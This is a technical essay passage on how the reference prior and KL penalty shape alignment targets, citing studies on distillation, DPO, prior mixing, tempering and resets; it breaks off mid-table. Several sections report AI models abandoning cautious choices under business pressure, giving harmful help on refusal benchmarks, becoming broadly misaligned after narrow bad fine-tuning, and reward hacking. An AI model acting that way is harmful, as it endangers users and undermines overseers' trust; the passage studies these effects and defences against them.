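Park tested four models on 20 business decisions, each with a cautious option and one that served the firm's other aims. In one, food contamination was below the legal limit but rising, and the model had to choose between halting production and continuing to monitor. Each decision had a neutral version and three versions that each added a different kind of pressure (from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors). Each model answered every version 50 times. A reversal means the model favoured the cautious option under neutral wording but the other option under pressure.

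| Model | Decisions where the cautious option was the default | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The comparison between the two Llama models is the most informative because they differ only in post-training. But it probably exaggerates the base model's flexibility. In the ten decisions where the base model favoured caution, it chose the cautious option only 58% of the time on average, so a small shift, or even chance variation across 50 samples, could reverse the majority. Resistance to pressure may also be desirable when the decision is about contaminated food.

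A fixed budget κ is harder to defend. Park infers it from behaviour rather than measuring it. In Wolf and colleagues' analysis of hostile prompts, each well-chosen sentence adds several nats, which suggests that a determined user can move a model much further than a sentence of ordinary business pressure does. The results show that aligned defaults are hard to shift by the normal means most organisations use, but they do not establish a hard limit.

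In another test, the two Llama models ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The base model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. The aligned model put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. Its average weights were about as far from equal as the base model's, with a distance of 0.300 compared with 0.316. Alignment had replaced one set of priorities with another of similar strength, so a designer who returns to the base model to avoid the annotators' priorities gets those of the pretraining data instead.

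### Priors that have lost rare behaviour

Many small models are distilled, meaning that developers train them on a larger model's outputs. Developers often distil first and then align the small model, using the distilled model as the prior. Cha and Cho argue for aligning before distilling, because distillation preserves common kinds of text and drops rare ones.

Recall here is the average log-probability that a model gives to samples from the true distribution, so a model that has become very unlikely to produce some kind of text scores poorly. Precision is the average log-probability that the true distribution gives to the model's samples. Tilting requires the prior to cover the good answers, not everything in the true distribution, so a loss of recall is harmful only if it includes some good answers.

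Cha and Cho describe two ways low recall obstructs alignment. In one, the sampling trap, the model generates its own training examples and starts out close to the prior, so it almost never produces the missing behaviour for the reward to reinforce. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. Lowering β doesn't change the samples that training starts with.

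The learning trap comes from the KL penalty on a reply y, which for a fixed π(y) grows without limit as p0(y) approaches zero. The paper acknowledges that real probabilities are rarely exactly zero, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of rarity. Making a behaviour 10,000 times as likely, from one in a million to one in a hundred, adds a penalty of 9.2β for each reply that shows it. At β = 0.1, that is 0.92 units of reward, which a strong reward can outweigh.

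Cha and Cho's version of the learning trap for DPO is wrong about the start of training. Let m be the log-probability of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one under the model being trained, and m0 the same margin under the prior. The gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair in proportion to σ(−z), where z = β(m − m0). Cha and Cho argue that if the chosen reply is very rare under the prior, z is large even when m is near zero, so the pair has almost no influence. But DPO normally starts with the model equal to the prior, so m = m0, z = 0 and σ(−z) is one half for every pair, however rare the chosen reply is.

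A related problem can appear later in training, as Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β = 1 and the prior has a margin of −3, which makes the rejected reply 20 times as likely as the chosen one. When training raises the margin to −1, the rejected reply is still 2.7 times as likely, but σ(−z) has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. They call this premature satisfaction. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the same increase in margin lowers σ(−z) only to 0.45.

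Whether the satisfaction is premature depends on what the designer wants. By the odds rule, a reward gap of 2 at β = 1 gives the target a margin of −3 + 2 = −1, which the model has already reached. A designer who wants the chosen reply to be more likely than the rejected one needs a smaller β or a different prior.

### How Cha and Cho tested their claim

Their controlled test uses points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution has eight equally likely Gaussian clusters, and the reward is highest at the centre of one of them. The high-recall prior is a mixture of six Gaussians fitted to samples from the true distribution, and it is distilled into smaller priors with four or three Gaussians. For the four-Gaussian prior, recall falls from −2.01 to −2.96 but precision stays at −2.27, so the distilled prior looks as good as the original if only sample quality is measured.

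They compared distilling before alignment with aligning the six-cluster model and distilling afterwards, over 20 random seeds and a range of values of β. Before alignment, the six-cluster model produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster one. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the models aligned first earned higher rewards, concentrated better on the rewarded cluster and varied less between seeds. Longer training did not fix the models distilled first. At β of 1 or more, some of those models had higher recall, but only because they spread probability widely without finding the right cluster. The models aligned first also earned higher rewards with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and with DPO, although DPO on a fixed set of pairs removed most of the difference in stability.

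In their language-model test, Cha and Cho treated the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model as the true distribution. They trained the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model, the high-recall prior, on 10 million of its texts, all beginning with the word "The". They then distilled this prior into a 135-million-parameter model after slightly sharpening its token probabilities, which makes likely tokens likelier. A text's reward rose with its probability under another small model, distilled with stronger sharpening. Over three seeds at β = 0.7, aligning before distilling gave higher reward and precision under both PPO and DPO. Recall was also higher under PPO, but slightly lower under DPO.

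These results support Cha and Cho's recommended order of steps, but are weaker evidence about the prior itself. In each comparison, the high-recall prior was also the larger model and the starting point of training, so any of the three differences might explain the result. The SmolLM2 test also doesn't involve rare behaviour, because strong sharpening produces a scorer that favours typical text. Cha and Cho acknowledge that their models are small, their rewards noise-free and their prompt unusually simple.

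### Does a stronger prior help?

In DPO, the prior enters only through the loss, so you can change it without changing the starting model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) did this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, with models that are now old. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They tried three priors for each: the SFT model itself, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct. Scores come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with GPT-4's own, with a correction to remove the advantage of longer replies. The table gives the best result over the values of β they tried.

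| Model trained | Before DPO | Itself as prior | Mistral Instruct as prior | Llama 3 70B as prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

On the same test, Mistral Instruct scores 20.55 and Llama 3 70B scores 34.40. Llama 3 70B, the strongest model, was the worst prior for the Mistral SFT model, and training with Mistral Instruct as the prior made Tulu 2 worse. Liu and colleagues concluded that a stronger prior helps only if it resembles the model being trained. Mistral Instruct and the Mistral SFT model come from the same base model, while Tulu 2 and Llama 3 70B are related more loosely, as members of the Llama family.

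Their conclusion rests on four pairings and one benchmark, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 are only loosely similar, since they do not share a tokenizer. But the conclusion has a plausible mechanism. When the prior differs from the starting model, z no longer starts at zero. Two unrelated models can easily disagree by 10 nats about the margin between two long replies, which at β = 1 puts the pair's weight close to 0 or 1 before any training. The vanishing updates that Cha and Cho describe can then occur from the start.

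The success with Mistral also looks partly like imitation. The best β was 1.0 when the stronger Mistral Instruct was the prior, compared with 0.01 when the model was its own prior. This weak tilt keeps the target close to Mistral Instruct, and the trained model scored just below it. A designer who has the weights of a better model from the same family could start from that model instead.

Later work supports using a stronger prior from the same family. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B models with a prior that had the same architecture and had already been preference-trained. When they replaced it with the usual SFT prior, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 34.7 to 29.3 for a model built from the base version, and from 49.5 to 45.3 for one built from Meta's instruction-tuned version. These runs used a modified DPO loss that sets the prior's margin to zero whenever the prior favours the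 rejected reply, so their target is not the ordinary tilt. They didn't try a prior from another family, so they did not retest whether the prior needs to resemble the model being trained.

They also found a limit to what a better prior can do. Even the aligned prior gave the rejected reply a higher probability in about 45% of the training pairs. Liu and colleagues' two SFT models did the same in about 56% of their validation pairs. Reply length may explain some of this, since a reply's total probability tends to fall with each added token.

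### Safety training in the prior

Inheriting the prior's behavior helps when the prior has a property that later training could destroy. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often the Olmo 3 checkpoints gave harmful help on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. The rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% for the SFT checkpoint of the chat model. Using the SFT checkpoint as the prior instead of the base model therefore lowers the log-odds of harmful help on such requests by 3.0 nats at any β. The rate ranged from 10.3% to 55.7% for checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, the kind that kept most of its variety.

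The most thoroughly trained checkpoint was not the safest. The finished chat model gave harmful help 3.9% of the time and the finished reasoning model 7.6%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the chat model's rate rose from 4.8% at its SFT checkpoint to 9.8% in its final version. A designer who wants a safe prior should therefore measure each candidate's safety rather than assume the last one is safest.

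Whether the prior was safety-trained matters particularly when someone fine-tunes it again. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or subtly wrong medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It also occurs in reinforcement learning when the grader rewards wrong answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in that setting, models trained only to be helpful became more misaligned than safety-trained ones.

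A KL penalty towards the aligned starting model is an obvious defence against emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested it in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of bad examples and added 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model to the usual supervised loss. Because training uses examples instead of a reward, the optimum is not the usual tilt, but the aligned model is still the anchor.

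| Bad examples used for training | Misaligned answers to general questions, no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment in every case, although each figure comes from a single run. It can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues created an algebra task in which the operation symbols swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%.

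The low probability of the correct answers under the prior can't fully explain the algebra result. The original model also scored 0% on a question-answering task in Faroese, yet it reached 44.6% after training with the penalty, slightly better than the 41.6% without it. A possible difference is that the original model was confident of the standard meanings in algebra, whereas in Faroese it had no strong tendency toward particular wrong answers. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy modestly, from 90.7% to 87.7%.

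Kaczér and colleagues preferred another method, which mixes in 5% of ordinary instruction data, selected because misaligned models assign it much lower probability than the aligned model does. This reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average, and models could still learn the algebra task, but they gave incoherent answers 11% to 15% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 2.3% under the KL penalty. They also cite work by Soligo and others in which misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty, so the penalty protects a model only while whoever trains it keeps the penalty in place.

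A penalty towards an unsafe model offers no such protection. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model with a poor safety record, using a reward for refusing harmful requests and a KL penalty towards the original model. Its rate of unsafe responses fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%. The penalty may not be the cause, because a different algorithm that also pulled the model towards its starting weights cut the rate to 9.9%, though it used different training data and a different budget.

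### Why a small average KL can hide a large change

The KL penalty in the training objective is an average over prompts. Suppose an aligned model complies with a dangerous kind of request once in 10,000 times, and fine-tuning makes it comply every time. On those prompts the KL divergence is at least log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats. If such prompts make up one in every 1,000 training prompts, they add only 0.0092 nats to the average, and at β = 0.1 the objective falls by less than 0.001 units of reward. If they never occur in training, they add nothing. Kaczér and colleagues computed their penalty on the fine-tuning data alone, so it limited changes on other prompts only to the extent that the model's behaviour on those prompts changed along with its behaviour on the fine-tuning data.

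One remedy is to measure the divergence on the prompts or tokens that matter most for safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a KL term computed on a separate set of safety prompts, which trains the model to match the aligned model's whole output distribution on those prompts, not just to refuse. If the dangerous requests in the example above made up a tenth of such a set, the same change would add at least 0.92 nats to the average KL over the set. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the same idea within a reply by concentrating the penalty on the tokens most relevant to safety.

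Someone still has to choose the safety prompts, and the model is no better protected than before against kinds of request missing from the set. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, found that different fine-tuning tasks erode different safety behaviours, so a fixed set can miss the ones a particular task affects. Before each pass through the data, their method selects from a pool of safe replies those that the current model reproduces worst and that conflict most with the direction of training. It then trains on these alongside the task. On models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, its average safety score was at least 5.1 percentage points higher than that of the best other method they tried.

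## Can the prior be mixed, tempered, moved or left out?

Base models give a prior more variety, and safety-trained models give harmful help less often, but a designer doesn't have to use one fixed model. The prior can combine several models, raise one model's probabilities to a power, or change with the model during training, and some methods omit the prior. Each option produces a different target, and some also change the temperature even when β stays the same.

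### Mixing several models

One way to combine two priors is to penalise distance from both:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β [w₁ KL(π, p₁) + w₂ KL(π, p₂)], where w₁ + w₂ = 1

Writing out the two divergences and collecting terms turns the square bracket into

E[log π(y) − w₁ log p₁(y) − w₂ log p₂(y)]

The last two terms are the logarithm of p₁(y)^w₁ p₂(y)^w₂. Let F be the sum of this product over all texts. Dividing by F gives a proper distribution, p_mix, and the bracket equals KL(π, p_mix) − log F. Since F does not depend on π, the target is the ordinary tilt with p_mix as its prior:

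p*(y) ∝ p₁(y)^w₁ p₂(y)^w₂ exp(r(y)/β)

This prior is a normalised geometric mixture, so the log-odds between any two replies are the weighted average of the two models' log-odds. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives this as the exact solution for any number of models. Earlier work by Le and others optimised a lower bound on the objective instead, which leads to a weighted harmonic mean of the probabilities.

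The weights must add up to 1 for β to remain the temperature. If a developer has a penalty of 0.1 towards one model and adds a penalty of 0.1 towards a second, the target becomes an equal mixture of the two at a temperature of 0.2, which halves the reward's influence on log-odds.

The table shows an equal mixture of two models that can give only three replies.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Geometric mixture | Plain average |
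|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.000001 | 0.0014 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Model 1's most likely reply almost disappears because it has very low probability under Model 2. A near-zero probability under any one model therefore acts as a veto, which a large enough reward advantage can overturn unless the probability is exactly zero. Here, X needs a reward advantage of 6β over Y to reach even odds, which is only 0.6 at β = 0.1. The harmonic mean penalises X much more, leaving it a probability of about four in a million.

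The veto is useful when it suppresses undesired text. Suppose a base model complies with a dangerous request half the time and an aligned model complies once in 10,000 times. If the two models word their refusals alike and their compliant replies alike, the geometric mixture complies 1% of the time and the plain average 25%. But the veto also suppresses good replies that only one model would write, so a geometric mixture is a poor way to combine the strengths of two very different models.

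The same paper bounds the loss from learning the reward from n preference pairs. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the penalised objective and 1/√n for the true reward, but the constants are large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the first bound is about 70,000 × C × log(R/δ)/n, where C ≥ 1 measures coverage, R is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, this bound exceeds the reward's full range until n passes 500,000. Liu and colleagues had 64,000 pairs in their DPO experiments.

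### Averaging probabilities instead

A designer who wants to keep replies that only one model writes can average the models' probabilities and use the result as a single prior. In *Learning When to Think*, Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. They averaged two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a fast one that answers directly and a slow one that reasons at length, and tilted the average with a reward for correct, short answers.

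In this target, the share of fast replies to a question depends on how well each mode scores on it. If the prior weights the two modes equally, the fast share is Z_f/(Z_f + Z_s), where Z_f and Z_s are the averages of exp(r/β) over fast and slow replies. Easy questions therefore get more fast replies, without a separate classifier to route them.

All the versions trained on the same fast and slow replies but used different priors to weight them. The table gives results on MathVision, a visual mathematics benchmark. The share of slow replies also covers two other benchmarks.

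| Prior | MathVision score | Average length in words | Slow replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 0.301 | 475 | 1.9% |
| Slow model | 0.439 | 5,902 | 97.4% |
| Average of the two | 0.606 | 1,058 | 24.1% |

When the prior was only the fast model or only the slow one, training almost eliminated the other model's mode, because long reasoning traces are extremely unlikely under the fast model and direct answers are unlikely under the slow one.

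The collection was 70% fast replies, so Lin and colleagues reweighted it to match the equal prior. Without this correction, the share of slow replies fell to 0.13% and the MathVision score to 0.260. Under the target formula, changing the prior from 50:50 to 70:30 divides the odds of a slow reply by only 2.3. That should leave at least 10% slow replies if training reaches the target, so most of the drop must have come from training itself.

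Temperature also affects the choice of mode, and a stronger tilt can favor the less accurate one. Suppose fast replies to a hard question are right 20% of the time and slow ones 80%, with a length penalty of 0.1 for slow replies. The target gives slow replies 70% of the probability at β = 0.2, but only 35% at β = 0.05. At the smaller β, almost all the probability is on correct replies, and the length penalty shifts it toward the short ones. But a trained model can't filter out its wrong guesses on a new question, so training it on a target with a very small β may teach it to guess.

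### A large model's prior with a small model's tilt

Models can also enter the mixture with negative weights. By the identity behind DPO, any fine-tuned model q_s is the tilted version of its base model p_s for some reward, with exp(r/β) proportional to q_s/p_s. A designer can apply that tilt to a larger base model, p_L:

p*(y) ∝ p_L(y) × q_s(y)/p_s(y)

If fine-tuning moved the small model's odds of a real citation against an invented one from 1:4 to 1:1, this target multiplies the large model's odds by 4. The two small models contribute only what fine-tuning changed, because the knowledge they share cancels out.

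*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) introduced this approach and found that it achieved most of the factuality improvement of fine-tuning the large model directly. The approach could also adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training. Its weak point is the division by p_s, because when the small base model gives a text a tiny probability, a small error in that probability can change the ratio greatly.

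### Tempering the prior

A tempered prior raises one model's probabilities to a power α before the tilt:

p*(y) ∝ p0(y)^α exp(r(y)/β)

Prior odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1 at α = 2 and 3 to 1 at α = 0.5. At α = 0, the prior has no effect, so every text starts out equally likely. Unlike β, α can change the 9-to-1 ratio between the two correct replies in the toy multiplication problem.

An exponent α above 1 helps when the model's most likely answers tend to be its best ones. An α between 0 and 1 helps when the model is overconfident. For example, α = 0.14 turns odds of 95 to 5 into 60 to 40. This works best on short answers. In a long reply, it also makes ungrammatical and irrelevant text relatively more likely, and it weakens the prior's penalty on length. If one reply is 100 tokens longer than another and each extra token lowers its log-probability under the prior by 1 nat, α = 0.9 reduces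 the longer reply's disadvantage from 100 nats to 90.

Some training objectives temper the prior implicitly. If a developer keeps a KL penalty of β and adds τ times the model's entropy to the objective, the target becomes

p*(y) ∝ p0(y)^(β/(β + τ)) exp(r(y)/(β + τ))

With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the exponent on the prior is 0.91 and the temperature is 0.11. If the log-probabilities of two long replies differ by 50 nats under the prior, the exponent reduces that gap to 45.5 nats before the reward is added, so even a small entropy bonus matters for whole texts.

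*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* treats α and the inverse temperature λ = 1/β as weights to fit from data. Its method, a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), extends the tempered formula to several language models and reward models, each with its own weight. One model generates candidate replies. For each candidate, the method adds up the weighted scores and subtracts the generating model's log-probability once, because the candidates already come from that model. It then picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to the exponential of the result.

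To fit the weights, the researchers take a small set of calibration prompts, generate candidates for each and check them against the true answers. They start with every weight at 1 and use gradient ascent to increase the average true reward of the selected candidates, with an optional penalty on large weights. The candidates and their scores stay fixed, so gradient ascent doesn't require generating any new text.

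Their first test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model supplied the prior, and an artificial reward favoured the correct answer at a rate they controlled. They fitted α and λ on 200 questions and tested on 4,041. Sampling from the prior alone was right 63.4% of the time, and taking its most likely answer was right 66.1% of the time. The fitted combination generally beat both the prior and the reward used alone.

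The fitted α was close to 0 when the reward was very accurate and larger when its accuracy was middling. When the reward did worse than random guessing (about 40% here), the fitted λ became negative, so the target moved away from high-reward answers. Calibration data can therefore reveal that a reward is worse than random guessing, which no default value of β would do.

The second test used GSM8K and four small language models. One model generated up to 200 candidates per problem, and all four scored them. Calibration again used 200 problems.

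| Model generating the candidates | One sample | SLOP, random selection | SLOP, highest score | Best simpler selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

The simpler rules pick the candidate with the highest score from one model or the highest unweighted sum. Fitting the weights improved accuracy by at most about three percentage points over the best of these rules, and not at all when Phi-3.5, the strongest model, generated the candidates. With Gemma as the generator, the fitted weight was 33.9 on Phi-3.5 and about zero on Gemma, so most of the gain came from having a better model judge the replies. A single sample from Phi-3.5 was more accurate than any combination that used a weaker generator. The scores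 were per-token averages, so the selected replies only roughly follow the whole-text formula.

The paper explains why adding more models may help little. In a simplified case with two possible answers and Gaussian errors, m equally reliable models whose errors have correlation η are equivalent to m/(1 + η(m − 1)) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above two.

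### Moving the prior during training

Many developers periodically replace the prior with the current model and carry on training, which they call a reference reset. Suppose the first stage reaches its target, p0 exp(r/β)/Z. If this becomes the prior for a second stage with the same reward and β, the new target multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) again. After k stages (the initial one and k − 1 resets), the model's distribution is

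p_k(y) ∝ p0(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

This is the original prior tilted at temperature β/k. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states the same result as a theorem. Moving the prior therefore lowers the effective β, so ten stages at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one stage at 0.01.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer takes an aligned model as the prior and trains it on the reward that aligned it, because the target then includes that reward twice. If the two runs use temperatures β₁ and β₂, the combined inverse temperature is 1/β₁ + 1/β₂, so two runs at 0.1 are equivalent to one run at 0.05. In the earlier example of a fault that the reward favours by 0.3, the second run would raise the share of faulty texts from 29% to 89%.

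When developers reset the prior between stages, the KL divergence they monitor can understate how far the target has moved from the original prior. In the toy multiplication problem, five stages at β = 1 lead to the same target as one stage at β = 0.2, which is 1.96 nats from the original prior, but no single stage moves more than 0.12 nats from its own prior. Developers who reset the prior should therefore also track the divergence from the original one.

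### Why reset the prior at all?

Resets lower the temperature, but developers can also do that by choosing a smaller β. The argument for resets is that they may make the same target easier to reach in training.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed prior can make training extremely slow. Its example has a single prompt, for which the base model gives the best reply at least one time in six. Basic policy-gradient training increases a reply's score in proportion to its current probability and its reward advantage over the average. A common, fairly good reply can therefore gain faster than a rarer, excellent one. The average reward rises while the best reply's probability collapses. The model then rarely produces the best reply, so it gets almost no signal to make that reply likely again.

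The number of training steps then grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the maximum reward. A KL penalty towards the original prior doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow such a high reward has little effect until the best reply's probability is close to zero.

Resets allow a strong penalty at each stage, which keeps the model close to a distribution that still produces the best reply. For models with fixed internal features and rewards that depend linearly on those features, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially. The required number of stages is β log(2C)/ε, where C is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best reply. With C = 6, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 249 stages and an effective temperature of 0.004. Changing β would not change the effective temperature, because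 the required number of stages is proportional to β.

The proof also assumes that each stage gets very close to its target. In this example, the permitted error is about six billionths of a nat, which no real training run would achieve. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so resets may work without it, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's training procedures, a long-training method called ProRL and the Kimi models among the systems that reset the prior. A recipe can have a moving prior without an explicit KL term. The Kimi recipes do this by fitting the log-ratio between the new and previous models to the reward, which keeps each update close to the previous model.

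Developers decide when to reset the prior in different ways. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reset it when validation scores on programming problems dropped sharply, or when progress stalled and KL suddenly jumped. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's stored state, so it is unclear which of the two changes helped training recover. Under this policy, the final effective temperature depends on how often training runs into trouble. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced TR-DPO, a version of DPO with a moving prior. TR-DPO either blends the current model's weights into the prior at every step or replaces the prior after a fixed number of steps. The paper reports that TR-DPO raised the probability of chosen replies and lowered that of unfamiliar text, whereas ordinary DPO raised the probability of unfamiliar text.

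*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether resets do more than lower β. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using either GRPO or DPO, and a larger reward model judged the results against reference summaries.

| Model | GRPO, fixed prior | GRPO, with resets | DPO | TR-DPO |
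|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points in three of the four GRPO comparisons but made little difference to DPO. For Pythia 1B with a fixed prior, none of the β values tried, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the resets. The researchers also kept the original prior and lowered the coefficient to β/i in stage i, which gives each stage the same target as resetting would. This schedule beat a constant β but still fell short of the resets, so the remaining difference must come from the path that training takes.

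Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage of resetting the prior to the end of each stage, when the reward has levelled off and training settles into regions where small changes to the model barely affect the score. They found that the reward model was more accurate in those regions. But resets required many more gradient steps, and the advantage did not carry over to instruction-following tasks from AlpacaFarm, where resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% on three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed prior.

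A designer who wants smaller steps without a steadily falling temperature can penalise distance from both the original prior and the latest model. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) does this by using a geometric mixture of the two as the prior for each update. If the original prior p0 has weight w and the reward r is fixed, repeated exact updates at temperature β converge to a distribution proportional to p0 exp(r/(wβ)). With β = 1 and w = 0.1, the effective temperature falls towards 0.1, whereas resetting the prior to the latest model each time would lower it towards zero.

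### Leaving the prior out

Some methods drop the prior and reward the model's entropy instead, to discourage it from repeating a few replies. Entropy is H(π) = −E[log π(y)]. If u is the uniform distribution over N possible strings, then

KL(π, u) = log N − H(π)

Maximising E[r(y)] + βH(π) is the same as maximising reward with a KL penalty towards a uniform prior u, which treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The target is proportional to exp(r(y)/β).

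The uniform prior is a poor one for language because almost all strings are gibberish. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and ten of them would continue a text sensibly at each step. Among strings of 100 tokens, gibberish then outnumbers sensible text by about 10³⁷⁰ to 1, a log ratio of 852 nats. At β = 0.1, sensible text needs a reward 85 higher than gibberish to be equally likely overall. The uniform prior also favours long strings, since each additional token multiplies the number of strings by 50,000. Without a limit on length, there are infinitely many strings, so no uniform distribution over them exists.

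Liu and colleagues tested this prior in DPO. They proved that removing the reference model from the DPO loss corresponds to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They also tried an intermediate case in which the SFT model supplied the prior without seeing the prompt, so it favoured fluent text whether or not the text was relevant. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score for each version of their Mistral model.

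| Prior | Best β | Score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 7.57 | 205 |
| SFT model, with the prompt | 0.01 | 16.25 | 359 |
| SFT model, without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 389 |
| Uniform | 100 | 12.84 | 745 |

The version trained with a uniform prior scored lowest of the three, and its replies were about twice as long as those from ordinary DPO. Adding back a prior for fluency alone removed most of the extra length.

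Even so, the model with the uniform prior wrote readable replies. At β = 100, its target is close to uniform over all strings, so training cannot have brought the model close to it. The model was fluent because it started from fluent SFT weights and its training was limited. The loss compared only the two replies in each pair and left the probability of every other string unconstrained.

Other methods without a reference model explicitly replace what the prior contributed. ORPO, for example, adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred replies, and SimPO divides log-probabilities by length. Liu and colleagues cite a score of 14.7 for ORPO in a comparable setting, which is between the scores for the uniform prior and well-tuned DPO.

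## What does a temperature mean in numbers?

The best β in Liu and colleagues' DPO experiments was 0.01 with one prior, 1 with another and 100 with a third, so a designer can learn little about the strength of a tilt from β alone. The strength also depends on the units of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If a checker starts awarding 100 points for a correct answer instead of 1, a β of 0.1 gives the same target as a β of 0.001 did before.

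A designer can judge a value of β by converting it into a quantity that doesn't depend on the units, such as the model's success rate or the number of samples that would have the same effect.

### The scale of the reward

Some training algorithms rescale rewards automatically. GRPO, in its usual form, samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the subtraction only sets the arbitrary zero point, but the division changes the effective temperature.

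The change can be large for a pass-or-fail reward. If the model passes with probability A, the reward's standard deviation is √(A(1 − A)). On a prompt with a 50% success rate, this is 0.5, so dividing by it widens the gap between a pass and a failure from 1 to 2. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, it is about 0.1, and the gap grows to about 10. A nominal β of 0.1 then acts like 0.05 on the first prompt and about 0.01 on the second. These effective values change during training as the success rates change.

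*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) removes the reward's scale by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the prior's replies to the same prompt that score no higher. For continuous rewards, the quantiles of the prior's replies are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the original units. Z then equals β(exp(1/β) − 1), and a given β has the same effect on every prompt. The best tenth of the prior's replies receives 15% of the target's probability at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1.

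The drawback is that quantiles discard the size of the differences between replies. If all the replies to a prompt are about equally good, the target favours the top tenth as strongly as it would if the other nine tenths were terrible.

### Preference odds

A reward model trained on human comparisons has a natural unit, because a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference. The tilt multiplies the odds between two such replies by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In general, if labellers choose y over y′ with probability P, the reward gap is log[P/(1 − P)], so

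target odds = prior odds × [P/(1 − P)]^(1/β)

At β = 1, the target odds are the prior's odds times the labellers' odds. At β = 0.1, they are the prior's odds times the tenth power of the labellers' odds.

| Labellers choose y over y′ | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.2 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
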